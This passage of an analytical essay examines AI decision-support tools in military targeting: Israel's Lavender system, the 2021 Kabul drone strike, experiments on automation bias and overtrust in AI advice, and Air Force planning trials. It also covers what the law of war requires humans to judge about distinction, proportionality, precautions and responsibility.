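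The military has also said that the tools "minimized collateral damage" and made the process more accurate, in a statement to The Washington Post reported by The Jerusalem Post. Combining more sources can improve a single identification. But testing whether the tools reduce civilian deaths would require comparing strikes with and without them under the same limits on those deaths, and by the officers' account the limits changed repeatedly in the first weeks of the war.

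The overall scale of the killing is now less disputed. In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000, after routinely disputing the figures of Gaza's Health Ministry (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). The toll covers ground fighting and every kind of strike, so it does not show how many people died because Lavender had marked someone.

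Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means by turning the killing into thousands of strikes that each looked legally defensible. He cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu told him to bring down buildings anyway. The exchange supports the officers' description of pressure for targets. It fits less well with Ben Daniel's claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI, because a government willing to bomb without approved targets might have found other ways to kill as many people.

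Better data would have reduced only some of the harm. If the reported limits are right, a hundred strikes that each killed 15 civilians would kill 1,500, even if Lavender had correctly identified every target as a junior fighter. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says that it assesses each strike individually. General Peter Gersten told a defence magazine in 2021 that in the US campaign against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

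## The 2021 Kabul strike and experiments on human reviewers

One Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target in Gaza. Before the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, people watched one car for eight hours, yet the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had picked out the car themselves and were watching live video, so neither outdated data nor trust in a machine explains the mistake.

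### Eight hours of watching a white Toyota

Three days before the strike, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. General Frank McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said at a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

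On the morning of the strike, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners. At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and a man in the compound handed its occupants a bag. A strike cell in Qatar followed the car and its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for the rest of the day.

McKenzie's account and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* explain how the cell misread Ahmadi's day.

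| What the cell saw | How the cell read it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | A very common car in Kabul |
| A man handing over a bag | A match with the airport attack | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| Men loading large containers | Explosives | Water for a home with an erratic supply |
| A fireball after the missile hit | More explosives in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

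A coincidence made the error worse. The men were unloading bags and jugs at a second compound, which contained an office of the aid group Nutrition and Education International. At about the same time, US forces received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies.

At 4.51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The missile struck two minutes later. McKenzie said this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to study the pattern of life around the target. Both can be true, because the cell had watched the car for hours but seen it in that courtyard for only two minutes.

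The cell reported two adult men at the scene. Staff who reviewed the footage found partly obscured figures moving in the compound. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that a later inquiry found evidence that children were there two minutes before the launch. The advocacy group CIVIC names the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five children aged between two and seven.

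### How confirmation bias worked

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led the inquiry and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The full report is secret, but Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes Said's conclusion that the causes were "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns".

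Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It differs from automation bias, in which a person defers to a machine, though the two can combine if the original belief came from a machine.

McKenzie said the intelligence about this Corolla was wrong. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, Said instead faulted how the intelligence was interpreted. Said's explanation fits the facts better. The warning about the first compound seems to have been sound, since militants launched rockets from there or nearby within a day. The mistake was connecting that warning to Ahmadi.

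A standard rule of probability shows how several weak signs can produce unjustified certainty:

new odds = old odds × (how often attackers show the sign / how often innocent people do)

Suppose a car leaving the compound has a 10 per cent chance of carrying attackers, or odds of 1 to 9. The cell then sees three signs, each 1.5 times as common among attackers as among ordinary drivers. If the signs are independent, the probability rises to about 27 per cent. But if analysts assume that each sign is five times as common among attackers, they will put the probability at 93 per cent. The two figures come from the same video and differ because of the estimate of how often an innocent man carries a bag or fills his car with containers.

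Watching for longer does not correct that estimate and may strengthen the mistake, because a busy working day gives observers more ordinary acts to misread. Software that scored cars by the same signs would also have flagged Ahmadi's car, unless somebody had given it better figures for innocent behaviour.

Missing data also contributed to the error. McKenzie said "we now know" that the second compound housed an aid office, which implies that the cell did not know at the time. The video was current but incomplete, and knowing about the office would have given the analysts an innocent explanation to consider. People made the decisive error in Kabul, but more information about the compound might have helped them avoid it.

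### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Experiments can measure how often advice changes a person's mind, which is hard to establish after a real strike. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on a military task, which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

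Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by checking features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its answer was right.

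People relied on the AI more as their background in AI increased, up to a point, and then relied on it less. The researchers measured background by people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

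People also relied less on the AI if they had done well in practice. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. When the adviser was well tested, people changed their answers most often for the human analyst.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to change them. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The results at the top of the scale also come from few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study supports giving operators more than a brief introduction to AI, but it does not show how much training is enough.

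### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to AI recommendations based on no information. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried.

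A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so they would take the task seriously. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them its advice was random.

| | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults |
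| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and gave them no new information. An army that counts a machine's agreement as a second check could make the same mistake.

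Their trust was less foolish than it may seem. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, then the chance that the adviser is right when they disagree is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time, a robot that guesses will be right in only 28 per cent of their disagreements. A robot that is 90 per cent accurate will be right in 78 per cent of them, so the participant should usually defer to it. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they never learned whether their answers were correct. Given that belief, it made sense for them to change their minds, but they were wrong to trust the robot without evidence of its accuracy.

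Neither study included a human adviser, so the results cannot show whether participants would have yielded as often to a confident colleague. Participants did keep some independence. They were less likely to change a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

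The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, they changed to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

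Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, although they say it covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. They count 516 trials, but 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce only about 519 even if the trials in which the AI agreed were included. Someone who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed would then count as refusing its advice.

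The finding about bad advice still holds despite this problem. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets probably did so more often than the public, since they scored 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

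Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

People may also trust machines less with values than with facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted the machine's moral understanding even when they agreed with its suggestion. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants people to keep making the value judgements, but the reasons participants gave may not be what influenced them.

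### From volunteers to commanders

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. The cadets' results are evidence against that assumption. Cadets also lack commanders' experience, which could make an officer better at spotting a bad recommendation or more confident in a mistaken hunch.

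Real stakes could also make mistakes either less or more likely than in an experiment. A real officer may take more care than a volunteer, who kills nobody by wrongly firing a simulated missile and faces no inquiry. But the volunteer is not expecting a bomb at the airport gate, and the fear of another attack made the cell in Kabul more willing to believe it was seeing a threat.

The experiments also did not let participants seek more information, which is the most useful thing a reviewer can do. Participants could accept or reject advice, but they could not request another photograph or ask who worked in a building. The results apply best to an officer who sees little besides a recommendation, like the Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system and had only moments to decide.

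If an army orders its officers to approve a machine's list, their compliance is policy rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction, and they doubt early reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds for each decision. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Training individual reviewers would not change a level set by their commanders.

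A more accurate machine may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. Overall errors can still fall, as long as the machine stays accurate. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half its mistakes, ten errors in 100 cases get through. If it is right 98 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches only a tenth of its mistakes, about two get through.

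### Where machines planned better than people

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that tested planning rather than identification. In the second, staff and software received a set of targets, aircraft and weapons and had to work out how to carry out the strikes.

The Air Force reported that in the first trial the software was seven times as fast as people and made no more mistakes. In the second, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch.

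The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software in the second trial was about as accurate as people, even though developers had only two weeks to build it. This is compatible with Claude's remarks, because people also produce plans that fail.

The third trial gave the clearest result in favour of machines. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from seven teams. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of those were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

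The comparison somewhat favours the software, because it compares the best machine with typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The third trial therefore did not thoroughly test the effect of weather, which was behind the sort of error Claude had described in the second trial. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and having people write such plans unaided would be hard to justify.

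In the second trial, two companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check those for a single problem. If 97 per cent were valid, nine of the 300 would still be flawed. Reviewers would do better to examine the few plans that a commander might use.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in the third trial, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This kind of planning suits machines because the goal is clear and software can calculate fuel, routes and timing. But the software does not check the target list, so even an excellent plan for striking Ahmadi's car would have killed the same people.

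### Changing what reviewers see and when

Designers can show how sure a system is and how old its data are. The cadets responded to such information, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a source described as well tested and 4.6 per cent after advice from one described as still in testing. But the researchers had assigned those descriptions regardless of whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label. A system that overstates its confidence would mislead officers who take care to consider that information.

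The date of the intelligence is more dependable than a confidence score because it does not rely on a model's estimate of its own accuracy. But a date helps only if it affects the decision, and officers reportedly went ahead with the Minab strike despite warnings that the intelligence was old. A display could also keep observations separate from interpretations. In Kabul, describing the scene as "men load containers" instead of "men load explosives" would have left open what the containers held.

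Another common proposal is to ask for the person's view before revealing the machine's. This records when advice changed someone's mind, which helps an organisation learn whether the changes were improvements. It is a weak safeguard by itself, because when the robot disagreed, most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants reversed answers they had already committed to.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring reviewers to think for a set time before they see the advice, or by showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They are worth testing on military tasks, but an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile has no time for them.

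Asking for the human view first would not have helped in Kabul, because the mistake was in the human view. Said proposed a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. The most useful question it could have asked was how often innocent people do what the analysts saw on the video. A red team can answer that only if it knows the city or can reach someone who does, and it will achieve little if it is given the analysts' conclusions along with the video.

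### Matching the checks to the risk

People cannot examine everything closely, so some designs vary the number of human checks. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose a controller that decides at each stage of targeting whether a person must verify the AI's work. The decision depends on the AI's confidence, the commander's tolerance for risk, the choice of weapon and the likelihood of harming civilians or friendly forces. Doubtful detections are queued for an analyst and confident ones can move ahead, but a person always makes the final decision to fire.

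This directs limited attention to detections where the software's confidence is low, but high-confidence errors can pass through the early stages unchecked. Suppose 700 detections in an hour score above the threshold. If 5 per cent are wrong, 35 errors go forward. If snow raises the error rate to 30 per cent without lowering the scores, 210 errors go forward and the controller does not detect the change.

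Random checks can expose the problem with little work. An analyst who examined 50 of the 700 would expect to find two or three errors in normal conditions and about 15 in the snow. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to search some of the raw imagery without prompting, which is the only way in their scheme to find targets that the AI missed.

The commander's tolerance for risk is harder to manage. It tends to rise when a threat seems close, so a controller that follows it would remove checks just when fear is distorting how people read the evidence. A higher authority could set a minimum number of checks in advance for cases where civilians may be present.

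### Pfaff's three tests of fit

Most of these remedies concern one reviewer and one recommendation. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that armies should assess people, data, software and procedures together.

Pfaff starts from the premise that a good record is not enough to justify trust. If software identifies a tank in a picture, a person can look and check, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work or what an enemy intends. Even the result may not show whether a plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Relying on experience is also risky, since people may trust an output because it matches what they already expect.

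Pfaff therefore proposes testing a system for three kinds of fit. Representational fit means the system makes the situation easier to understand. Inferential fit means it helps people form plausible explanations and reason soundly under uncertainty. Adaptive fit means feedback improves decisions over time.

The tests apply well to the Kabul strike. The cell's picture of the city fitted the place badly because it did not identify the aid office. The cell also settled on one explanation and read later events as support for it. A system with good inferential fit would have kept the innocent explanation as a possibility and pointed to evidence that could distinguish between the two.

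Pfaff's further aim of "cognitive resonance" between users and machine outputs carries a risk, because in Kabul everything the cell saw matched what it expected. Pfaff also wants systems to expose uncertainty and encourage critical inquiry, which should counter that risk, but a buyer who measured fit by how comfortable operators felt would reward the wrong system. A better measure would be how often the operators and the system together identify buildings and vehicles correctly in exercises where examiners know the answers and have planted innocent people who look suspicious.

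Adaptive fit may be the hardest test because it depends on finding out what a strike did. Central Command acknowledged possible civilian deaths about six hours after the Kabul strike, but its leaders kept defending the choice of target, and McKenzie did not admit the mistake until 17 September. By then The New York Times had identified Ahmadi and published a video investigation. After documents from the military's first inquiry came out in 2023, Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union asked in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* how many other people the military had killed through the same bias. Where nobody investigates on the ground, a wrong strike can be recorded as a success, and both analysts and software will learn from that error.

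## What the law of targeting requires a person to judge

Pfaff's tests concern how well a targeting system works. The law of war sets a separate standard, and a strike can breach it even when every person and machine followed the procedure. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which contains three rules that matter here:

- **Distinction** (Articles 48 and 52). Forces may attack only military objectives. A building is one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
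- **Proportionality** (Article 51). Forces may not launch an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage they expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions** (Article 57). People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

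If attackers are unsure whether the enemy is using a school, a house or a place of worship for military action, Article 52 also requires them to presume that it is not.

### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. Much of it binds them anyway as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. According to Just Security, the definition of a military objective and the duty to take precautions are both customary law. In the US view, however, an attacker who honestly and reasonably believes that a target is military has satisfied the rule of distinction, even if the belief is wrong.

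Until 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon then reversed this position, but Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, doubts the change will have much effect. The old manual already prohibited attacks based on speculation, and the evidence a commander needs seems to be the same under both versions.

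Neither version specifies a required level of confidence. The 2023 manual lists factors to consider, including the time available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the value of the attack. Most of these also affect the strike threshold calculated earlier, but Voss thinks commanders weigh them by intuition and experience because nobody can quantify them.

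The presumption applies only when somebody is in doubt, which is a weakness in automated targeting. If a database lists a school as a barracks with no sign of uncertainty, a reader has no reason to doubt the entry, and the school's protection then depends on the duty to verify.

### Facts and values in the same rule

Most of the legal duties involve both questions of fact and questions of value. A visitor could settle whether a building is a barracks, but two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive.

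| Duty | Factual part | Evaluative part |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | What do people use the building for now? | Is the advantage from destroying it definite enough? |
| Verify the target | How old is the record, and what other sources exist? | How much remaining doubt is acceptable? |
| Minimise harm | What would each weapon do to the street? | How much extra cost or risk should the attacker accept to spare civilians? |
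| Avoid excessive harm | How many civilians would probably die? | Are those deaths excessive for this advantage? |

Software can help with everything in the middle column if it has good data. The dispute is mostly about the right-hand column.

### One casualty estimate, five situations

Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example stands beside a workshop, and software correctly estimates that a strike at noon would kill five of the people working there. Whether the strike is lawful still depends on what else the commander knows.

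| Situation | Noon strike | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy will fire the rockets this afternoon at ships landing troops, and nothing else would stop it | Probably lawful | Large, immediate advantage and no safer option |
| The warehouse holds only spare tyres for army lorries, which the enemy can replace in a day | Probably unlawful | Five deaths are excessive for so little |
| The rocket motors will stay until tomorrow, and the workshop empties at six | Unlawful | Waiting a few hours is a feasible precaution |
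| Destroying an isolated bridge would stop the rockets equally well | Unlawful | The commander must choose the safer target |
| The enemy removed the motors this morning and has abandoned the building | Unlawful | It is no longer a military objective |

In the third and fourth situations, the strike is unlawful because the commander could gain a similar advantage without the five deaths, even though they might not be excessive for the advantage gained. A program that compared the estimate with a fixed limit of, say, ten deaths would approve all five strikes.

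An average estimate of five deaths could mean that five people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one in twenty chance of killing a hundred. The protocol does not specify how much extra weight, if any, a commander should give to the small chance of a disaster.

### Whether software can calculate proportionality

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the international law scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that AI decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a calculation and displace the ethical and legal reasoning it needs. She sees this as part of an older military habit of turning hard judgements into thresholds and statistical models.

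The difficulty is easy to see if one tries to write the rule as a formula. A strike might be lawful when

H ≤ kA

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the military advantage and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software could estimate part of H by counting probable deaths, although H also includes injuries and wrecked homes. A has no natural unit, because one strike may delay an offensive by a day and another may kill a skilled commander. The protocol gives no value for k, so whoever enters one has made the moral judgement, and the computer only applies it.

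Machine learning does not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to label past strikes "excessive" or "not excessive" before a program could try to learn k from them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that the program would need precise labels for terms that may be deliberately vague in the law.

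Dorsey also worries about how numbers affect the people who use them, citing the US military's "non-combatant casualty cutoff value". If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this figure, the decision went to someone more senior. The Pentagon had dropped the term from its doctrine by 2018. The figure was never meant to define what was lawful, but a commander with a cutoff of 20 might come to treat 19 deaths as routine, even though a single death can be excessive if the military advantage is trivial.

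Numerical estimates can still inform these judgements, and Dorsey accepts that AI tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. Some armed forces already use computerised casualty estimates, which their commanders treat as one source of information among several. Better estimates would prevent mistakes. Even a wise commander will probably misjudge a strike if they believe that a house holds five people when it holds twenty.

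Jensen, a law professor, goes much further, arguing that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it. On this view, the standard should be the best possible application of the law, whether by a person or a machine. Jensen cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen also cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the usual test, what a reasonable military commander would have decided, as a product of history that states could replace.

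The roboticist Ronald Arkin had made the best-known practical case for machines about a decade earlier. He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. He added that it does not act out of anger or revenge and can quickly combine information from many sensors. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke rules written in advance. He expected that robots could in time obey the law better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

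Arkin's argument is persuasive for distinction, because testers can show a machine 1,000 buildings whose use they know and count its mistakes. They can't test proportionality this way, because there is no agreed set of correct answers about what counts as "excessive". They could compare the machine's answers with those of a panel of experienced commanders, but agreement would show only that the machine matches the panel on those cases.

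It is hard to prove that people judge proportionality more accurately than machines, because there are no agreed correct answers to check either against. Accountability is a better reason to keep people in charge of this judgement. A commander has to justify the weight given to civilian lives, and a superior or a court can reject the justification and punish the commander. A language model can also write a justification, but nobody can punish the model if the justification is rejected.

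The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, states in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful. Computer outputs may inform that judgement but not replace it, because the law binds the people who use a system, not the system itself.

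Jensen agrees that commanders keep their legal duties when they send out an autonomous weapon. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a person may judge a whole class of attacks in advance or must judge each one. If a weapon is released for an hour against warships in an empty stretch of sea, the facts might not change in that time, but in the port town several of the situations in the table could arise on the same day.

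### Whether the duty to verify covers the data

Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target and does not mention targeting software. The legal researcher Natali Gbele argues in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that attackers who use AI to help identify targets must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable.

This builds on existing law, under which commanders who attack from a distance depend on intelligence services but must still assess how reliable the information is. Gbele also cites a review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, written for the war crimes tribunal on the former Yugoslavia. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. If software now does part of that work, it makes sense for the duty to cover the software.

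Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), applies this to data. Planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and set it to flag old information. In Bo's view, failing to do this properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Just Security argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data, and the strike on the school in Minab shows why. The US manual gives similar examples, including another look at the target from the air and "reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals".

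A commander can't inspect a neural network, but different people can share the work of checking the system. Engineers can measure how often the software is wrong in the relevant terrain, database owners can date their entries, and the commander can refuse to rely on a system that comes without this information. Gbele questions whether an attacker who relies on an opaque system can satisfy the duty. This doubt probably goes too far, since testing can show how often a system is wrong without explaining why, as it does with sniffer dogs.

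Under a wider duty, a force might also certify its software and use that as an excuse to treat every output as verified. But Article 57 concerns the particular building under attack, and knowing that a program labels 95 per cent of buildings correctly does not verify that this one is a barracks.

### What is feasible with thousands of targets

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time and technology available. As Voss explains, the US manual requires commanders to be diligent but not to make every possible check, and it lets them consider other demands on their staff and aircraft. The Department of Defense also maintains that commanders may lawfully act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

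Gbele cites reports that nearly 2,000 targets were hit in the first four days of the 2026 war on Iran. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target's record with a recent image and search for the address online. Checking 2,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. Working eight hours a day, 32 analysts could finish in the first four days of the war, or nine could finish in the two weeks before the first strike.

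Whether a check is feasible depends on when the force starts it and how many people it assigns. A crew facing a launcher that is about to fire lacks time to check, but a force that plans to hit a fixed building chooses the day, so it has a much weaker case for skipping the check. It may have good reason to open a campaign with many strikes at once, because surprise can protect its aircraft and troops. But it could still strike the targets it has checked and leave doubtful ones for later, unless one of them poses an urgent threat.

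Better tools should also raise the legal standard. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining data. If a force owns software that can compare 2,000 entries with public maps in an hour, it can hardly call the comparison impractical. AI can therefore increase what the law requires of a force as well as the number of targets it can strike. But a force might keep its duties lighter by never buying the software. The duty to maintain an effective intelligence system limits that tactic, although no treaty specifies how much a state must spend.

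### Who is responsible for a mistake

A state can breach the law of war without any individual committing a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security considers a mistake based on an old database entry well short of that. Bo is more willing to infer guilt. Bo says that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence that attackers intended the harm or consciously accepted the risk. That inference would be stronger if officers had seen and ignored warnings, especially warnings about a particular building. Individuals would be easier to punish under US military law, which makes dereliction of duty an offence even when it results from negligence.

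These routes all assume that somebody was at fault. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned of its limits, and it may have learned new behaviour since they finished it. The commander did not choose that attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

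Jensen answers this type of objection by pointing to the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In Jensen's reading, responsibility extends beyond whoever launches the weapon to commanders at every level and to the people who develop, review and approve it. Jensen also draws on the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms because they do not require proof of criminal intent.

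Sparrow's argument is weaker when the errors are foreseeable. If tests show that 5 per cent of a weapon's targets will be civilian and a commander releases it in a town anyway, the commander has accepted those deaths. If nobody tested the weapon, using it was reckless. That leaves errors that careful testing could not have revealed, and ordinary weapons can also fail in ways nobody foresaw. But Jensen's answer has a practical weakness, because when dozens of people share responsibility, each can blame someone else. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee, although the target had passed through three meetings and two military staffs.

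Decision-support systems raise almost the opposite worry, because there is always a person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who gets 20 seconds to approve a name, with no access to the evidence, could end up in this position. The ICRC calls someone who approves an attack solely because of a computer's output a "human rubber stamp".

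A person can rely on other people's work and still exercise judgement. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by cloud. The pilot has not seen the target, gathered any intelligence on it or analysed the law, but a targeting team that included a lawyer has reviewed it. The arrangement is defensible if the team did its work, but not if the team assumed that the database was right and the pilot assumed that the team had checked.

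Blaming the approver is fair only if they had enough time and information to notice the mistake and enough authority to stop the strike. Otherwise, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and staffing. An approver who knows the check is ineffective may still share the blame, since they can report it or refuse to sign. Bo suggests better logs of decisions in AI systems. A log of what the approver saw, and for how long, would help investigators tell a careless officer from one who had no chance to catch the mistake.

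### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on how long they operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make. It would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require that a person be able to supervise them and step in as far as feasible.

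It would also restrict these weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. The ICRC (2026) repeated this limit in a working paper for talks in Geneva. A warehouse is a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it, so the limit would keep autonomous weapons away from many of the places whose status is hardest to establish. Current data would still be necessary, because a barracks can become a school.

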